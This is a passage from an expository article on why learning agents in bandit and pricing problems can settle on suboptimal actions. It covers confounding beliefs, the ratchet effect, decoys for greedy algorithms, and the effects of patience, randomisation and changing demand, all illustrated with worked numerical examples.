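The simplest way to avoid the trap is never to charge a price close to $1. The seller still chooses prices myopically, but only from those outside a forbidden band. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, forbidding prices within 20 cents of $1 kept her total loss to about 7 customers' revenue, even after 10,000 customers. With a band of only 5 cents on each side, the loss levelled off at about 40 customers' revenue, because she still learned little from prices just outside the band.

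She can also experiment only when her belief is close to 2/3. In the best version they simulated, she charges $0.50 whenever her belief is within 0.3 of 2/3, and the myopic price otherwise. At $0.50, 95% of customers buy if demand is steep and 65% if it is flat. From an even prior, two sales in a row lower her belief to about 0.32, and two refusals in a row raise it to about 0.98. Either is enough to end the experiment. After 2,000 customers, she had lost about 4 customers' worth of revenue.

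The loss depends on which price she uses to experiment. With $1 as the "experiment", she lost between 113 and 144 customers' revenue over the same period, because she learned nothing from that price and used it over a wider range of beliefs.

Under both remedies, the chance of a sale always differs between the two curves by at least some fixed amount. Harrison and colleagues show that the seller's expected error then falls exponentially with the number of customers. The expected loss from each further customer also falls exponentially, so the total expected loss stays bounded. They conclude that looking for the exactly optimal policy has little practical value.

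That conclusion applies to a seller who counts every customer equally and knows that one of two given curves is correct. There is no obvious way to extend the forbidden band to more than two curves. Harrison and colleagues expected the second remedy, in which the seller experiments whenever her learning slows down, to generalise better.

### Curves without a trap

A myopic seller sometimes needs no remedy. In another example from Harrison and colleagues, prices range from $0 to $4 and both possible demand curves are S-shaped logit curves. They cross at about $0.95. If demand is steep, the best price is close to $0.80, where 88% of customers buy, while fewer than 1% buy at $1.50. If demand is flat, the best price is close to $3.13, where 36% still buy.

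In the linear example, an unsure seller charges a price between the two extremes. Here a compromise would work poorly because it would be too high for nearly everyone if demand is steep and needlessly low if it is flat. If she assigns a probability of 0.54 to flat demand, she expects about 61 cents per customer at either $0.87 or $3.12, but only 44 cents at $1.30. The crossing price would earn about 60 cents per customer, slightly less than she expects from charging $0.87.

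As her belief rises past 0.54, her best price therefore jumps from $0.87 to $3.12, skipping the uninformative price of $0.95. She never charges that price, so she has no confounding belief. At $0.87, her chance of a sale is about 79% on the steep curve and 64% on the flat one, and the difference is larger at $3.12, so every customer gives her useful evidence even though she isn't looking for it. In simulation, her loss levelled off at about 3.8 customers' revenue.

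She escapes because of the shapes of the demand curves, but most sellers may be less lucky. In numerical experiments with other families of demand curves, Harrison and colleagues usually found a confounding belief that the seller's beliefs cannot jump over.

### A seller who values information

So far the seller has been myopic. Harrison and colleagues study this case because companies that set prices with Bayesian estimates commonly behave this way. We might expect a Bayes-optimal seller to try other prices instead of staying at one that reveals nothing.

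In the linear example with δ = 0.5 and a belief of exactly 2/3, moving the price y dollars away from $1 lowers today's expected revenue by 0.5y². The customer's response then shifts the seller's belief up or down by about 0.27y. If she charged the best price for her new belief from then on, she would gain about 0.013y² per customer on average. At δ = 0.5, all later customers together count as much as one customer today, so she would recover only about a fortieth of the loss. A smaller price change would not help, because the loss and the gain both shrink in proportion to y².

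This calculation leaves out what she could gain by continuing to experiment. To include it, we can show that no policy is worth more than

1 + (q − 2/3)²

to a seller with belief q. The limit certainly holds if she has no customers left, since she then earns nothing. And if it holds from tomorrow on, Bellman's equation shows that it holds today too, whatever price she charges. So it holds for any number of customers. At q = 2/3 the limit is 1, which is also the value of charging $1 forever, 0.5 / (1 − 0.5). No amount of experimenting can beat that.

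So 2/3 remains a confounding belief at this δ. Whether it is also a learning trap depends on what she charges at nearby beliefs. If her belief is a small distance g from 2/3, the myopic price is about 0.60g away from $1. An approximate solution of Bellman's equation near 2/3 puts the optimal price at δ = 0.5 about 0.62g away from $1. The patient seller therefore experiments only slightly more than the myopic one.

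McLennan proved in 1984 that such traps can survive when the seller cares about the future. He too considered two linear demand curves, and he showed that for suitable curves the optimal policy leads to incomplete learning with positive probability for every δ from 0 up to some positive limit. When δ is small, the optimal price stays close to the myopic one and responds to beliefs in nearly the same way, so beliefs still cannot cross from one side to the other. McLennan could show this without working out the optimal policy for every case, a problem that Harrison and colleagues described in 2010 as still unsolved.

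Making the seller more patient also cannot create a new confounding belief. Loertscher and McLennan point out that the uninformative price yields only today's revenue, so it can be optimal only at a belief where it is already myopically optimal. For a sufficiently patient seller it isn't optimal even there, because she would rather give up some revenue today for information she can use for a very long time.

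### The ratchet effect

McLennan's proof relied on a barrier that beliefs could not cross. He and Simon Loertscher later showed that a learning trap can occur without one. Their paper has circulated since at least 2012, and the EconBiz catalogue lists a 2023 version on SSRN, an online repository of working papers.

Their mechanism is already at work in the linear example. Near 2/3, each customer either shrinks or widens the gap between the myopic seller's belief and 2/3 by about 16%, with nearly equal probability. One step closer and one step away do not cancel out, because

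0.84 × 1.16 ≈ 0.974.

After 50 steps of each kind, the gap is about 27% of its original size. As the seller moves closer to 2/3, she experiments less and her next steps are smaller, so she has trouble getting away again. When she moves farther away, her steps are larger and can quickly bring her back. Loertscher and McLennan call this a stochastic ratchet effect.

The typical gap shrinks even though a Bayesian agent's future beliefs must average to its present belief. Near 2/3, the average gap stays the same, since the factors 0.84 and 1.16 average to 1, but that average combines many small gaps with a few very large ones.

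The logarithm turns these repeated multiplications into a sum. Here the logarithm of the gap changes by an average of

½ ln 0.84 + ½ ln 1.16 ≈ −0.013

per customer. Loertscher and McLennan prove that if this average is negative near a confounding belief, an agent that starts close enough will probably converge to it. They adapt the law of large numbers, which implies that a long sum of steps with a negative average drifts towards minus infinity. The logarithm of the gap goes to minus infinity exactly when the gap itself goes to zero. An unlucky run can still carry the agent out of the area where the average is negative, but the closer it starts, the less likely this is. If the average is positive, the agent has no chance of converging to the confounding belief without starting there.

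This condition also covers cases where beliefs cross 2/3. Suppose the seller experiments much more aggressively, moving her price 4.5 cents away from $1 for every 0.01 of gap between her belief and 2/3. Each customer then shifts her belief by about 1.2 times the gap. One response carries it past 2/3, to a fifth of the original distance on the other side, and the other takes it to 2.2 times the original distance. The product of 0.2 and 2.2 is 0.44, which is less than 1, so her belief still tends to converge to 2/3. If each customer shifted it by 1.5 times the gap, the factors would be 0.5 and 2.5. Their product is 1.25, so her belief would not converge to 2/3. The product equals 1 when the shift is √2, or about 1.41, times the gap.

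### More than two hypotheses

With two hypotheses, a belief can only move towards the confounding belief or away from it. With three, the agent's belief is a point in a triangle, and evidence can also move it sideways. A sideways step in either direction increases the distance to the confounding belief, so if all learning near that belief were sideways, the agent could never converge to it.

Loertscher and McLennan therefore require the average change in the logarithm of the distance to the confounding belief to be negative from every direction. When the steps are small, this means that the average squared movement along the line to that belief must exceed the average squared movement at right angles to the line.

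They construct examples that meet this condition for any finite number of hypotheses. With three hypotheses, we can describe one as a café owner who blends tea from three kinds of leaf in proportions a₁, a₂ and a₃. One kind tastes much more bitter than the others if she uses a lot of it, but she doesn't know which. If it is the first, a customer likes the blend with probability

1/2 + 0.5 × (1/9 − 0.8a₁² − 0.1a₂² − 0.1a₃²),

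and the other two hypotheses move the 0.8 to a₂² or a₃².

An equal blend pleases half of all customers whichever leaf is bitter, so their reactions give the owner no evidence about which one it is. It is also the best blend if she thinks each of the three leaves is equally likely to be the bitter one. If she suspects the first leaf more than the others, she uses a little less of it, and customers' reactions to the new blend then give her a little evidence.

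In this example, when her belief is near the equal belief, it moves only directly towards it or away from it. Suppose her probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the next customer likes her blend, the first probability rises to about 0.407, and if not, it falls to about 0.393. A customer who likes the blend therefore increases the distance to the equal belief by about 11%, and one who doesn't reduces it by about 11%, so one of each leaves the distance smaller. She may converge to the equal blend and please 50% of her customers, although the right blend would please about 53%.

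Loertscher and McLennan extend this to agents that care about the future by showing that the optimal policy changes smoothly as δ rises from 0, provided that the myopic problem is smooth and has a single best action at every belief. If the average change in the logarithm is strictly negative for a myopic agent, it therefore remains negative for an agent with a small enough δ, though the theorem doesn't give a threshold. They expect that a trap is possible for any δ below 1 if the agent learns little enough from each observation, but they have not managed to prove it.

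### When an uninformative action exists

A learning trap of this kind requires an action for which all the hypotheses give the same probability of each outcome. If two demand curves cross, the seller has an uninformative price where they meet, and she will usually still have one if either curve shifts a little. If her customers could buy none, one or two units, the two hypotheses would have to give the same chance of selling one unit and the same chance of selling two, both at the same price, which in general would be a coincidence.

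According to Loertscher and McLennan, an uninformative action must meet (n − 1)(k − 1) conditions when there are n hypotheses and k possible outcomes. A seller with three possible demand curves faces two conditions but can adjust only her price, so she will usually have no uninformative price. The café owner also has three hypotheses, but she can vary two proportions independently (the third is whatever remains). Loertscher and McLennan conclude that such traps are typical when each observation has two possible outcomes, such as success or failure, and exceptional otherwise.

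History can make an action uninformative even when, by this count, no such action should exist. Suppose the law has fixed a shop's price at $1 for decades. The owner knows very accurately how many customers buy at $1, and she has ruled out any demand curve that predicts a different number. The remaining curves therefore all pass through the same point. When the law changes and she can set any price, $1 is the only price that won't help her tell which of these curves is right.

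## Conditions under which the best action is found

The seller near $1 learns almost nothing from a small price change because each customer's response is largely random. If demand had no randomness, she could tell from a one-cent change which curve she faces. Aghion and colleagues therefore begin with payoffs without noise. The agent chooses a number x, receives f(x), and would receive the same amount if it chose x again. It doesn't know the function f, but it has a prior over possible functions and maximises its expected discounted payoff.

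Learning is adequate if f is analytic (as every polynomial is), or if f is smooth and has a single peak. Both proofs concern Bayes-optimal agents with a positive δ. A myopic agent would not give up any payoff to learn.

### When tiny experiments are enough

Suppose the weather in the greenhouse never varies, and the gardener can turn his dial by any amount. At setting 5 the temperature is 18°C whether he has a heater or a cooler. If he turns the dial up by a hundredth of a step, the thermometer shows either 18.01°C or 17.99°C, so he knows which unit he has. The trial raises his expected loss that day from 4 to 4.0001, while knowing which unit he has is worth about 0.44 even at δ = 0.1.

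A similar argument applies to any smooth function with a single peak. Suppose the agent has settled on an action where the payoff curve slopes. It can take a tiny step of size ε, see whether its payoff rises or falls, and then take a larger step of size h uphill. The trial risks a loss proportional to ε for one period, while the larger step brings a gain roughly proportional to h in every later period. The agent can make ε as small as it likes compared with h, so the trial is worthwhile even if the agent thinks a slope is very unlikely. The doctor could not shrink her experiment in this way, because she had to treat at least one whole patient.

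The agent can therefore settle only where the curve is level. If the curve is level only at its peak, any action the agent settles on is the best one.

Knowing the slope is not enough to find the highest peak, because a curve with several peaks is also level at the lower ones. But the values of an analytic function on any interval, however short, determine the whole function. Suppose the agent knows its payoff is a quadratic function of x and observes 90.9399 at x = 4.99, 91 at x = 5 and 91.0599 at x = 5.01. The only quadratic through these three points is 100 − (x − 8)², so the agent can go straight to the peak at x = 8.

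Other analytic functions may take more than three trials to identify, and it may be that no finite number determines the function exactly. But some finite number will give the agent a good enough chance of finding a better action. The delay reduces the value of that improvement by a fixed factor, and the agent can place the trials in so short an interval that it gives up almost no payoff while running them. Some set of tiny trials is therefore worthwhile as long as a better action may exist.

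These arguments rely on very precise observations. In the quadratic example, the evidence of curvature is a difference of 0.0002 between twice the middle payoff and the sum of the other two. Aghion and colleagues show that if the noise is small enough, the agent still ends up close to the maximum payoff with high probability.

How small it must be depends on the problem. If the greenhouse temperature varied by about 0.01°C from day to day, the gardener could turn his dial by a tenth of a step. The temperatures predicted by his two hypotheses would then differ by 0.2°C, so one day would be enough to tell which was right, at an expected loss of 0.01. If the temperature varied by about 3°C, he would need about 225 days at the new setting before the random error in his average fell to 0.2°C.

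### A spike that is not worth finding

Smoothness alone does not guarantee adequate learning. In one of Aghion and colleagues' counterexamples, a smooth payoff function has a broad peak of height 1 and, somewhere far away, a narrow spike of height 2. The agent finds the broad peak easily but learns nothing about the spike's location from small steps around that peak.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the spike is equally likely to be in any of 20 places, that a trial in the right place earns 2, and that a trial in a wrong place earns nothing. With δ = 0.9, staying on the broad peak is worth 10. An agent that searches until it finds the spike earns nothing at first and 2 per period afterwards, which is worth on average

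(1 − 0.9²⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 8.8.

A shorter search would not be worthwhile either, so the agent stays on the broad peak forever. It would search if there were 16 places or fewer.

The doctor who gave up on the new treatment thought she was probably right. This agent, in contrast, is certain that a better action exists and that it is earning half of what it could. It also knows that it would lose more reward by searching for that action than it would gain by finding it.

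An analytic function cannot be exactly flat between two peaks, so a spike cannot be hidden in one this way. In practice, this may make little difference. A bell-shaped spike of height 2 is analytic and its tails extend everywhere, but if its standard deviation is 0.01, it adds less than 10⁻²¹⁷¹ to the payoff one unit away. An agent could in principle detect that if it observed payoffs exactly, but not with any realistic amount of noise.

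### A buyer with an unknown limit

In Aghion and colleagues' other counterexample, the payoff function has a single peak but is not smooth. A seller offers one unit per period to the same buyer, who accepts any price up to a fixed limit, his reservation price. Unlike the buyers in Loginova and Taylor's model, he doesn't refuse strategically. The seller's revenue rises with her price up to that limit and drops to zero above it.

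Let a be the highest price he has accepted and b the lowest he has refused. The seller considers every limit between a and b equally likely. She can charge a forever, or she can raise her price by a small amount ε and keep the higher price if he accepts. He almost certainly will, and the increase is then worth ε / (1 − δ). With probability ε / (b − a) he refuses, and she loses a sale worth a. She gains nothing on average from the experiment if

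a / (b − a) ≥ 1 / (1 − δ), or equivalently a / b ≥ 1 / (2 − δ).

A smaller increase doesn't help, because the possible gain and the risk of losing the sale both shrink in proportion to ε. A larger increase is worse, because the buyer is more likely to refuse it. So the seller stops experimenting once the inequality holds.

With δ = 0.9, the seller stops experimenting when the accepted price is at least 0.909 times the refused one. Suppose the buyer has accepted 0.60 and refused 0.65, a ratio of about 0.923. If she tries 0.61, she has an 80% chance of earning an extra 0.01 in every period, worth 0.1 in total, and a 20% chance of losing 0.60 today. Her expected loss of 0.12 exceeds her expected gain of 0.08, so she keeps charging 0.60, although she is practically certain that he would pay a little more.

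Learning fails for different reasons in the two examples. The spike's owner could experiment with little loss but would learn nothing useful, while the seller could learn from a small price increase but only at a substantial loss.

Aghion and colleagues tentatively suggest that the typical outcome lies between certain success and certain failure, with the agent attaining the maximum payoff with some probability. For instance, an agent that has not yet found the broad peak might happen on the spike while looking for it. (An agent that does not discount the future at all, they prove, learns adequately whatever the shape of the function.)

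### Rewards that are informative about other actions

An agent doesn't need to experiment if it can learn about an action without taking it. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2022) describes an agent choosing between an uncertain arm and an arm that always pays 1. The agent sees the uncertain arm's reward in every period, whichever arm it chooses. The myopic policy is then Bayes-optimal, and the agent learns everything it needs.

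More often, the reward from one action is only indirect evidence about others. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when this evidence is enough for a greedy agent to find the best action. Their agent starts with some data and a list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. It then repeatedly finds the function on the list that best fits all its observations and takes the best action under that function. The rewards it observes are noisy.

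Whether the agent finds the best action depends on whether the true function has a decoy. This is the paper's term for another function on the list whose best action is inferior in reality but earns exactly what the decoy predicts. An agent that believes the decoy will take that action, and the results will keep confirming its belief.

Suppose a baker can use more or less sugar and more or less salt, and each ingredient separately affects her cakes' ratings, which are measured relative to the average. In truth, more sugar adds 0.6 and less subtracts 0.6, while more salt adds 0.2 and less subtracts 0.2. The best recipe has more of both and scores 0.8. After some misleading early ratings, the baker believes that more sugar adds only 0.2 and that more salt subtracts 0.2. She therefore uses more sugar and less salt, and expects a score of 0.4. The recipe's true score is also 0.4, so she has no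 reason to change it.

If a decoy exists and the agent starts with one observation of each action, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's best action forever. Without a decoy, the agent's total expected loss grows only with the logarithm of time. For example, in a problem with two arms whose success rates add up to 1, an agent that keeps using an arm with a success rate of 0.3 will learn that the other arm's rate is 0.7.

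Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all linear problems like the baker's, and in almost all problems where the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards, as it might in the spike example. Even most polynomials have decoys, although polynomials are analytic and a Bayes-optimal agent would find their peaks if there were no noise.

The failure proved for polynomials can be very small. Slivkins and colleagues let the agent choose only from a grid of actions, and they build the decoy by shifting the true curve one grid step to the side and lowering it slightly. If the payoff is 1 − (x − 0.30)² and the grid step is 0.01, the decoy is 0.9999 − (x − 0.29)². An agent that believes the decoy chooses 0.29 instead of 0.30 and loses 0.0001 per period. This counts as failure because the loss never ends, however small it is. The mistake would also be hard to detect, because the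 two curves differ by only 0.0002 at 0.30. With noise of standard deviation 1, it would take about 25 million trials there to bring the random error in the average down to that size.

The positive half of the theorem doesn't carry over directly to Bayesian agents, even myopic ones. The gardener's problem has no decoy, because his two hypotheses agree only at setting 5, which isn't the best setting under either. The agent that Slivkins and colleagues study would pick whichever hypothesis fits better, choose setting 7 or 3, and soon learn which unit it had. The Bayesian gardener hedges between the hypotheses and stays at 5, as the seller stays at $1.

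The absence of decoys therefore protects an agent that commits to one hypothesis at a time, but not necessarily one that hedges. Having many hypotheses doesn't help the hedging agent either. According to Slivkins and colleagues, Banihashem and coauthors showed in 2023 that the Bayesian version of the greedy policy also fails if its prior rules out no possible reward function.

### Patients who differ

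So far the doctor has treated all her patients as alike. If she can see how they differ, a treatment that looks bad on average may still look best for some of them, and she will learn about it by treating those patients as well as she can. Problems in which the agent sees such information before each choice are called contextual bandits.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that a greedy agent choosing between two arms needs no deliberate experiments if the contexts satisfy a condition called covariate diversity. The motivating example is medicine, where deliberate experiments on patients may be unethical. There, the condition means roughly that the patients who receive each treatment must differ enough for the doctor to work out how its effect depends on their characteristics. The paper also proposes an algorithm called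 Greedy-First, which begins greedily and starts to explore only if its data suggest that it should. In the paper's simulations, Greedy-First explored less than standard algorithms and performed better.

Goldenshluger and Zeevi show in *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* that a little variety is not always enough when there are two arms whose average rewards are linear functions of one characteristic. Suppose the arms are treatments, the characteristic is age, half the patients are young and half are old, and one of two hypotheses is true. The table gives the average benefit of each treatment. The actual benefit varies randomly from patient to patient.

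| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1, old patients | 0 | −1 |
| Hypothesis 1, young patients | 0 | 1 |
| Hypothesis 2, old patients | 0 | 1 |
| Hypothesis 2, young patients | 2 | 1 |

A doctor who believes hypothesis 1 gives A to old patients and B to young ones, and sees average benefits of 0 and 1. She would see the same averages under hypothesis 2, where she would be giving every patient the wrong treatment. She can tell the hypotheses apart only by giving someone a treatment she thinks is inferior.

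Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that, for any policy, the expected number of wrong choices among n patients grows at least in proportion to ln n in the worse of the two cases. This is the same rate as in an ordinary bandit problem, so seeing the patients' ages does not improve it.

Their theorem covers all policies, whether myopic, Bayes-optimal or neither, but it counts mistakes without discounting them. A doctor who discounts future benefits may accept a risk of permanent mistakes. Suppose her δ is 0.9 and she gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.95. Using the other treatment on one patient lowers that patient's expected benefit by 0.9. Even if that trial revealed the truth for certain, she would have only a 0.05 chance of gaining 1 per later patient, which is worth 0.45 in total after discounting. So she never tries it, and if hypothesis 2 is true, she gives every patient the wrong treatment.

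Suppose that some patients are middle-aged. Because the effects are linear in age, both treatments have an average benefit of 0 for them under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2. The doctor loses nothing by giving them either treatment, and their results gradually reveal which hypothesis is true. In this example, including middle-aged patients restores learning for both myopic and Bayes-optimal doctors.

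Slivkins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for greedy agents in linear problems. If the relevant characteristics of each arm vary independently and in enough directions, there are no decoys, even when the variations are very small. But this variation helps only with effects that depend on the characteristics that vary. If a new treatment works equally well for everyone, no patient is a better candidate for it than any other, so a doctor who underestimates it enough may never use it again.

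Variety among patients also helps less if the doctor has no formula linking different patients. If she knows only that similar patients respond similarly, her results for young patients are weak evidence about old ones. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are again typical in this setting.

### A world that changes

The prospector stayed away from the creek because his belief that it was good stopped changing when he left. If the creek could change, his belief would too. Suppose that each night a good creek has a 1% chance of turning bad and a bad one has a 1% chance of turning good. While he works for wages, his belief drifts back towards one half. If a myopic prospector left after one empty day with a belief of 1/3, his belief would pass his cutoff of 0.4 after 26 nights, and he would start panning again. He would keep coming back for as long as he lived, even though he cares nothing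 about the future.

Changing demand can also free the myopic seller from her learning trap at $1, but it doesn't let her charge every price. Suppose demand has a 1% chance of switching between steep and flat after each customer. If she assigns a probability of 2/3 to flat demand, that probability falls to about 0.663 before the next customer arrives, and she sets her price slightly below $1. She then learns a little from each customer again.

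But once her belief is below 2/3, evidence cannot raise it above that level, and the drift towards one half lowers it further. She will then never again charge more than $1, even during long periods when demand is flat and the best price is $1.33. If her belief starts above 2/3, the drift eventually takes it below.

A seller who values information may do better. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, study a Bayes-optimal monopolist in continuous time whose demand curve changes at random. They find two regimes. In one, the seller experiments to an extreme degree and tracks the current demand curve well. In the other, she experiments moderately, tracks it poorly, and eventually charges only some of the prices available to her, much like the myopic seller who stays below $1.

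The regime depends on how heavily the seller discounts the future and how often demand switches. She gains less from an experiment if she is impatient or if what she learns about demand soon goes out of date. The optimal policy changes abruptly at the boundary between regimes, so a slight change in her patience can determine whether she tracks demand well or poorly.

### Choosing at random

An agent that doesn't meet any of these conditions can still learn if it sometimes chooses at random, like the doctor whose occasional mistakes led her back to the new treatment. The simplest such policy is ε-greedy, which picks the arm that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any arm at random. If ε is 0.02, a doctor with two treatments gives the one she thinks is worse to 1% of her patients, and she keeps doing so long after she is sure it is worse.

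Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, avoids this waste. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and takes the best action under that hypothesis. The doctor whose first patient was not cured believes with probability 0.069 that the new treatment is good, so she gives it to the next patient with that probability. If it is good, her belief cannot fall to zero, so she keeps trying it and eventually becomes certain. If it is bad, she tries it less often as her belief falls.

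Cohen and Treetanthiploet design a randomised policy that stays close to the Bayes-optimal one. The agent gives each arm i a score aᵢ, which is its expected immediate reward plus a premium for what the agent would learn from it. It then chooses the probabilities uᵢ of taking each arm to maximise

Σᵢ uᵢaᵢ + λH(u), where H(u) = −Σᵢ uᵢ ln uᵢ.

H is the entropy of the choice, which is zero if the agent always picks the same arm and highest if it picks all arms equally often. In the solution, uᵢ is proportional to exp(aᵢ/λ). If two arms have scores 0.7 and 0.5 and λ is 0.05, the agent picks the lower-scoring arm about 1.8% of the time.

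Cohen and Treetanthiploet prove that learning is complete if rewards are bounded and using every arm infinitely often would reveal everything. The agent reduces λ as its uncertainty falls. If it neglected one arm, its remaining uncertainty about that arm would keep λ above some positive level. Every arm would then have a minimum probability of selection, so the agent could not neglect that arm.

The policy is only approximately Bayes-optimal, but the approximation improves as the agent learns. If λ is proportional to the remaining variance, the expected loss compared with the optimal policy is at most a constant times that variance. For an agent that picks the best-looking arm at the start and keeps it, the corresponding bound is proportional to the standard deviation, which shrinks more slowly. The constant in the first bound is unspecified, although the second bound is given exactly, so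 the comparison is of little use when the agent is still very uncertain.

In the doctor's problem too, randomising lowers the next patient's chance of a cure. After one failure, the new treatment's expected cure rate is 0.345 below the standard one's, and Thompson sampling uses it with probability 0.069, so the chance falls by about 2.4 percentage points. At δ = 0.9 this loss exceeds the value of the information to the doctor, so a Bayes-optimal doctor would not randomise.

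## Patience and the probability of never learning

After one failure, a doctor with δ = 0.9 would give up on the new treatment, but a more patient doctor would try it on a second patient. However patient she is, another trial lowers one patient's expected chance of a cure by at most 0.4, because she can then return to the standard treatment, which is still as good as before. The loss is not limited in this way if a trial can permanently lower the rewards she can attain. But if the trial leads her to a treatment that is better by 0.4 per patient, the improvement is worth 0.4 / (1 − δ), which is 4 at δ = 0.9, 40 at δ = 0.99 and 400 at δ = 0.999.

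### How many failures are enough

The prospector's wage is 0.2, a good creek yields a nugget on half of all days, and he starts with an even prior. The exact value of his stopping belief p* depends on δ as follows.

| δ | Stopping belief p* | Empty days before he leaves | Chance of abandoning a good creek | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.266 |
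| 0.9 | 0.108 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.309 |
| 0.99 | 0.0130 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.342 |
| 0.999 | 0.0013 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.349 |

The last column is his expected discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, which is the constant daily wage that would be worth the same to him.

When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a permanent improvement becomes ten times as valuable, but he stays only three days longer because each empty day halves the odds that the creek is good.

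The chance of abandoning a good creek shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − δ. After n empty days, the odds that the creek is good are the prior odds multiplied by (1 − h)ⁿ, which is also the chance that a good creek yields nothing for n days. With an even prior, the two are equal. He leaves once the odds fall to p* / (1 − p*), and the formula for p* turns this into

s(1 − δ) / [(h − s)(1 − δ(1 − h))].

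With his numbers, this is about 1.33(1 − δ) when δ is near 1. The last empty day may push the odds below this value, but not below half of it. So the chance that he abandons a good creek is between about 0.67(1 − δ) and 1.33(1 − δ). It is positive for every δ below 1, because some finite run of empty days always makes him leave.

The doctor's results are less conclusive than a nugget, but patience helps her in the same way. She stops when failures outnumber cures by one if δ = 0.9, by two if δ = 0.99, and by three if δ = 0.999. Her chance of abandoning a good treatment falls from 1/9 to 1/81 to 1/729.

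Patience does less to prevent incomplete learning when there is little to gain from learning. If the prospector's wage were 0.49, a good creek would earn him only 0.01 more per day. Even with δ = 0.99, he would leave after one empty day. He would therefore abandon a good creek half the time, but doing so would lose him only 2% of what he could have earned.

An agent may fail to discover a good arm even if it never completely stops trying it. *BorN Exponential Bandit* analyses a model in which the agent can divide each period between a safe and a risky arm. The optimal policy never stops exploring, but as long as the risky arm produces no success, its share of each period falls towards zero, so a good arm may never succeed. Suppose the prospector pans for one day, then half a day, then a quarter, and so on. He pans for two days in total, and a good creek has a one in four chance of yielding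 nothing in that time.

### A seller patient enough to escape

In some problems, enough patience eliminates the risk of never learning. Easley and Kiefer treat high and low discount rates as special cases of their control problem (a high discount rate means a low δ). The seller whose two possible demand curves cross at $1 behaves very differently at high and low rates.

If she assigns a probability of 2/3 to flat demand, $1 is the best price today, and at δ = 0.5 she charges it forever. At δ = 0.99, charging $1 forever is not optimal, because she can expect to earn more by first charging the next ten customers $0.50. She concludes that demand is steep if at least nine of them buy and flat otherwise, and charges the best price for that curve from then on. The ten low prices reduce her expected discounted revenue by about $1.20, but she identifies the right curve about 91% of the time, which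 raises her expected revenue from later customers by about $2.15.

This was her only possible confounding belief, since greater patience cannot create new ones. Her belief must still converge, and it can now converge only to certainty about the true curve, so she learns completely with probability one even though δ is below 1.

A seller who becomes almost certain that demand is steep charges about $0.78, and her customers' responses to that price keep testing her belief at no extra cost. The prospector has no such test, because he learns nothing once he goes back to working for wages.

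Loertscher and McLennan point out that in McLennan's 1984 example, a very patient seller's optimal price jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other as her belief changes. At the belief where it jumps, two prices are optimal.

### As δ approaches 1

If someone told the prospector at the start whether his creek was good, he would earn 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 per day on average. The values in the last column of the table approach this full-information payoff. Aghion and colleagues prove that an agent who doesn't discount always learns adequately, and that a discounting agent's average payoff approaches the full-information level as δ approaches 1.

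In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent could spend the first 100 periods testing all the arms and then keep the one with the best results. Those periods carry 1 − δ¹⁰⁰ of the total discounted weight, which is about 10% at δ = 0.999 and 1% at δ = 0.9999. A longer test makes mistakes rarer, and its share of the weight is also negligible if δ is close enough to 1. The optimal policy does at least as well as this plan, so its permanent mistakes must become either very rare or very small as δ approaches 1.

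The theorem concerns the average payoff, but the prospector's total expected loss, compared with knowing the truth from the start, grows with patience because he spends more days at bad creeks before giving up on them. The loss rises from 0.41 at δ = 0.9 to 0.79 at δ = 0.99 and 1.14 at δ = 0.999.

Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, showed that the optimal policy approaches the rule of least failures as δ approaches 1. Under this rule, the agent picks the arm that has failed the fewest times and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. The result holds for independent arms that yield successes and failures and share the same prior, which must meet a mild regularity condition.

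A patient agent values an arm for how good it might turn out to be, and each failure makes it less likely that the arm almost never fails. At δ = 0.9, an arm with one cure and two failures has a Gittins index of 0.516, and an arm with one failure and no cures has an index of 0.500, so the doctor chooses the first. Under Kelly's rule the doctor would choose the second, which also has the higher Gittins index once δ is close enough to 1.

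An agent that followed the rule of least failures forever would keep returning to every arm that sometimes fails, and would learn each arm's success rate. Jacko lists "the Gittins index rule leads to incomplete learning" among the myths about bandit problems because it is true only under discounting. This is a fair correction to the general claim, but it doesn't weaken Brezzi and Lai's theorem, which is about discounting agents.

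The limiting rule learns, but it also gives many patients the worse treatment. Suppose one treatment cures 80% of patients and the other 60%. The doctor uses each until it fails and then switches, so she treats an average of 5 patients in a row with the better one and 2.5 with the worse one. In the long run, a third of all patients get the worse treatment, and the overall cure rate is about 73%. Jacko notes that Robbins's rule of staying with a treatment after a success and switching after a failure, of which Kelly's is a slight variation, has the same defect.

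As δ approaches 1, optimal policies approach the least-failures rule, even though their average payoff is close to the maximum and the rule's falls far short of it. This is possible because Kelly's result applies to a given record of successes and failures. For any such record, the optimal choice agrees with the rule if δ is close enough to 1, but at any fixed δ the agent eventually reaches longer records where the two disagree. Jacko reports that Kelly described three stages of the discounted optimum. The agent first gathers information by following the least-failures rule, then moves further and further away from it, and finally always chooses the same arm. With more patience, the first stage lasts longer but takes up a smaller share of the agent's total discounted time.

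### Counting every patient equally

A policy can waste its first million periods without lowering its long-run average reward. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, used a more demanding measure, regret. After n periods, regret is n times the best arm's expected reward per period, minus the policy's expected total reward.

They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the true reward distributions are. For success rates between 0 and 1, they proved that such a rule must use an inferior arm with success rate θ at least about

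ln n / I(θ, θ*) times on average,

where θ* is the best arm's rate and

I(θ, θ*) = θ ln(θ / θ*) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ) / (1 − θ*)].

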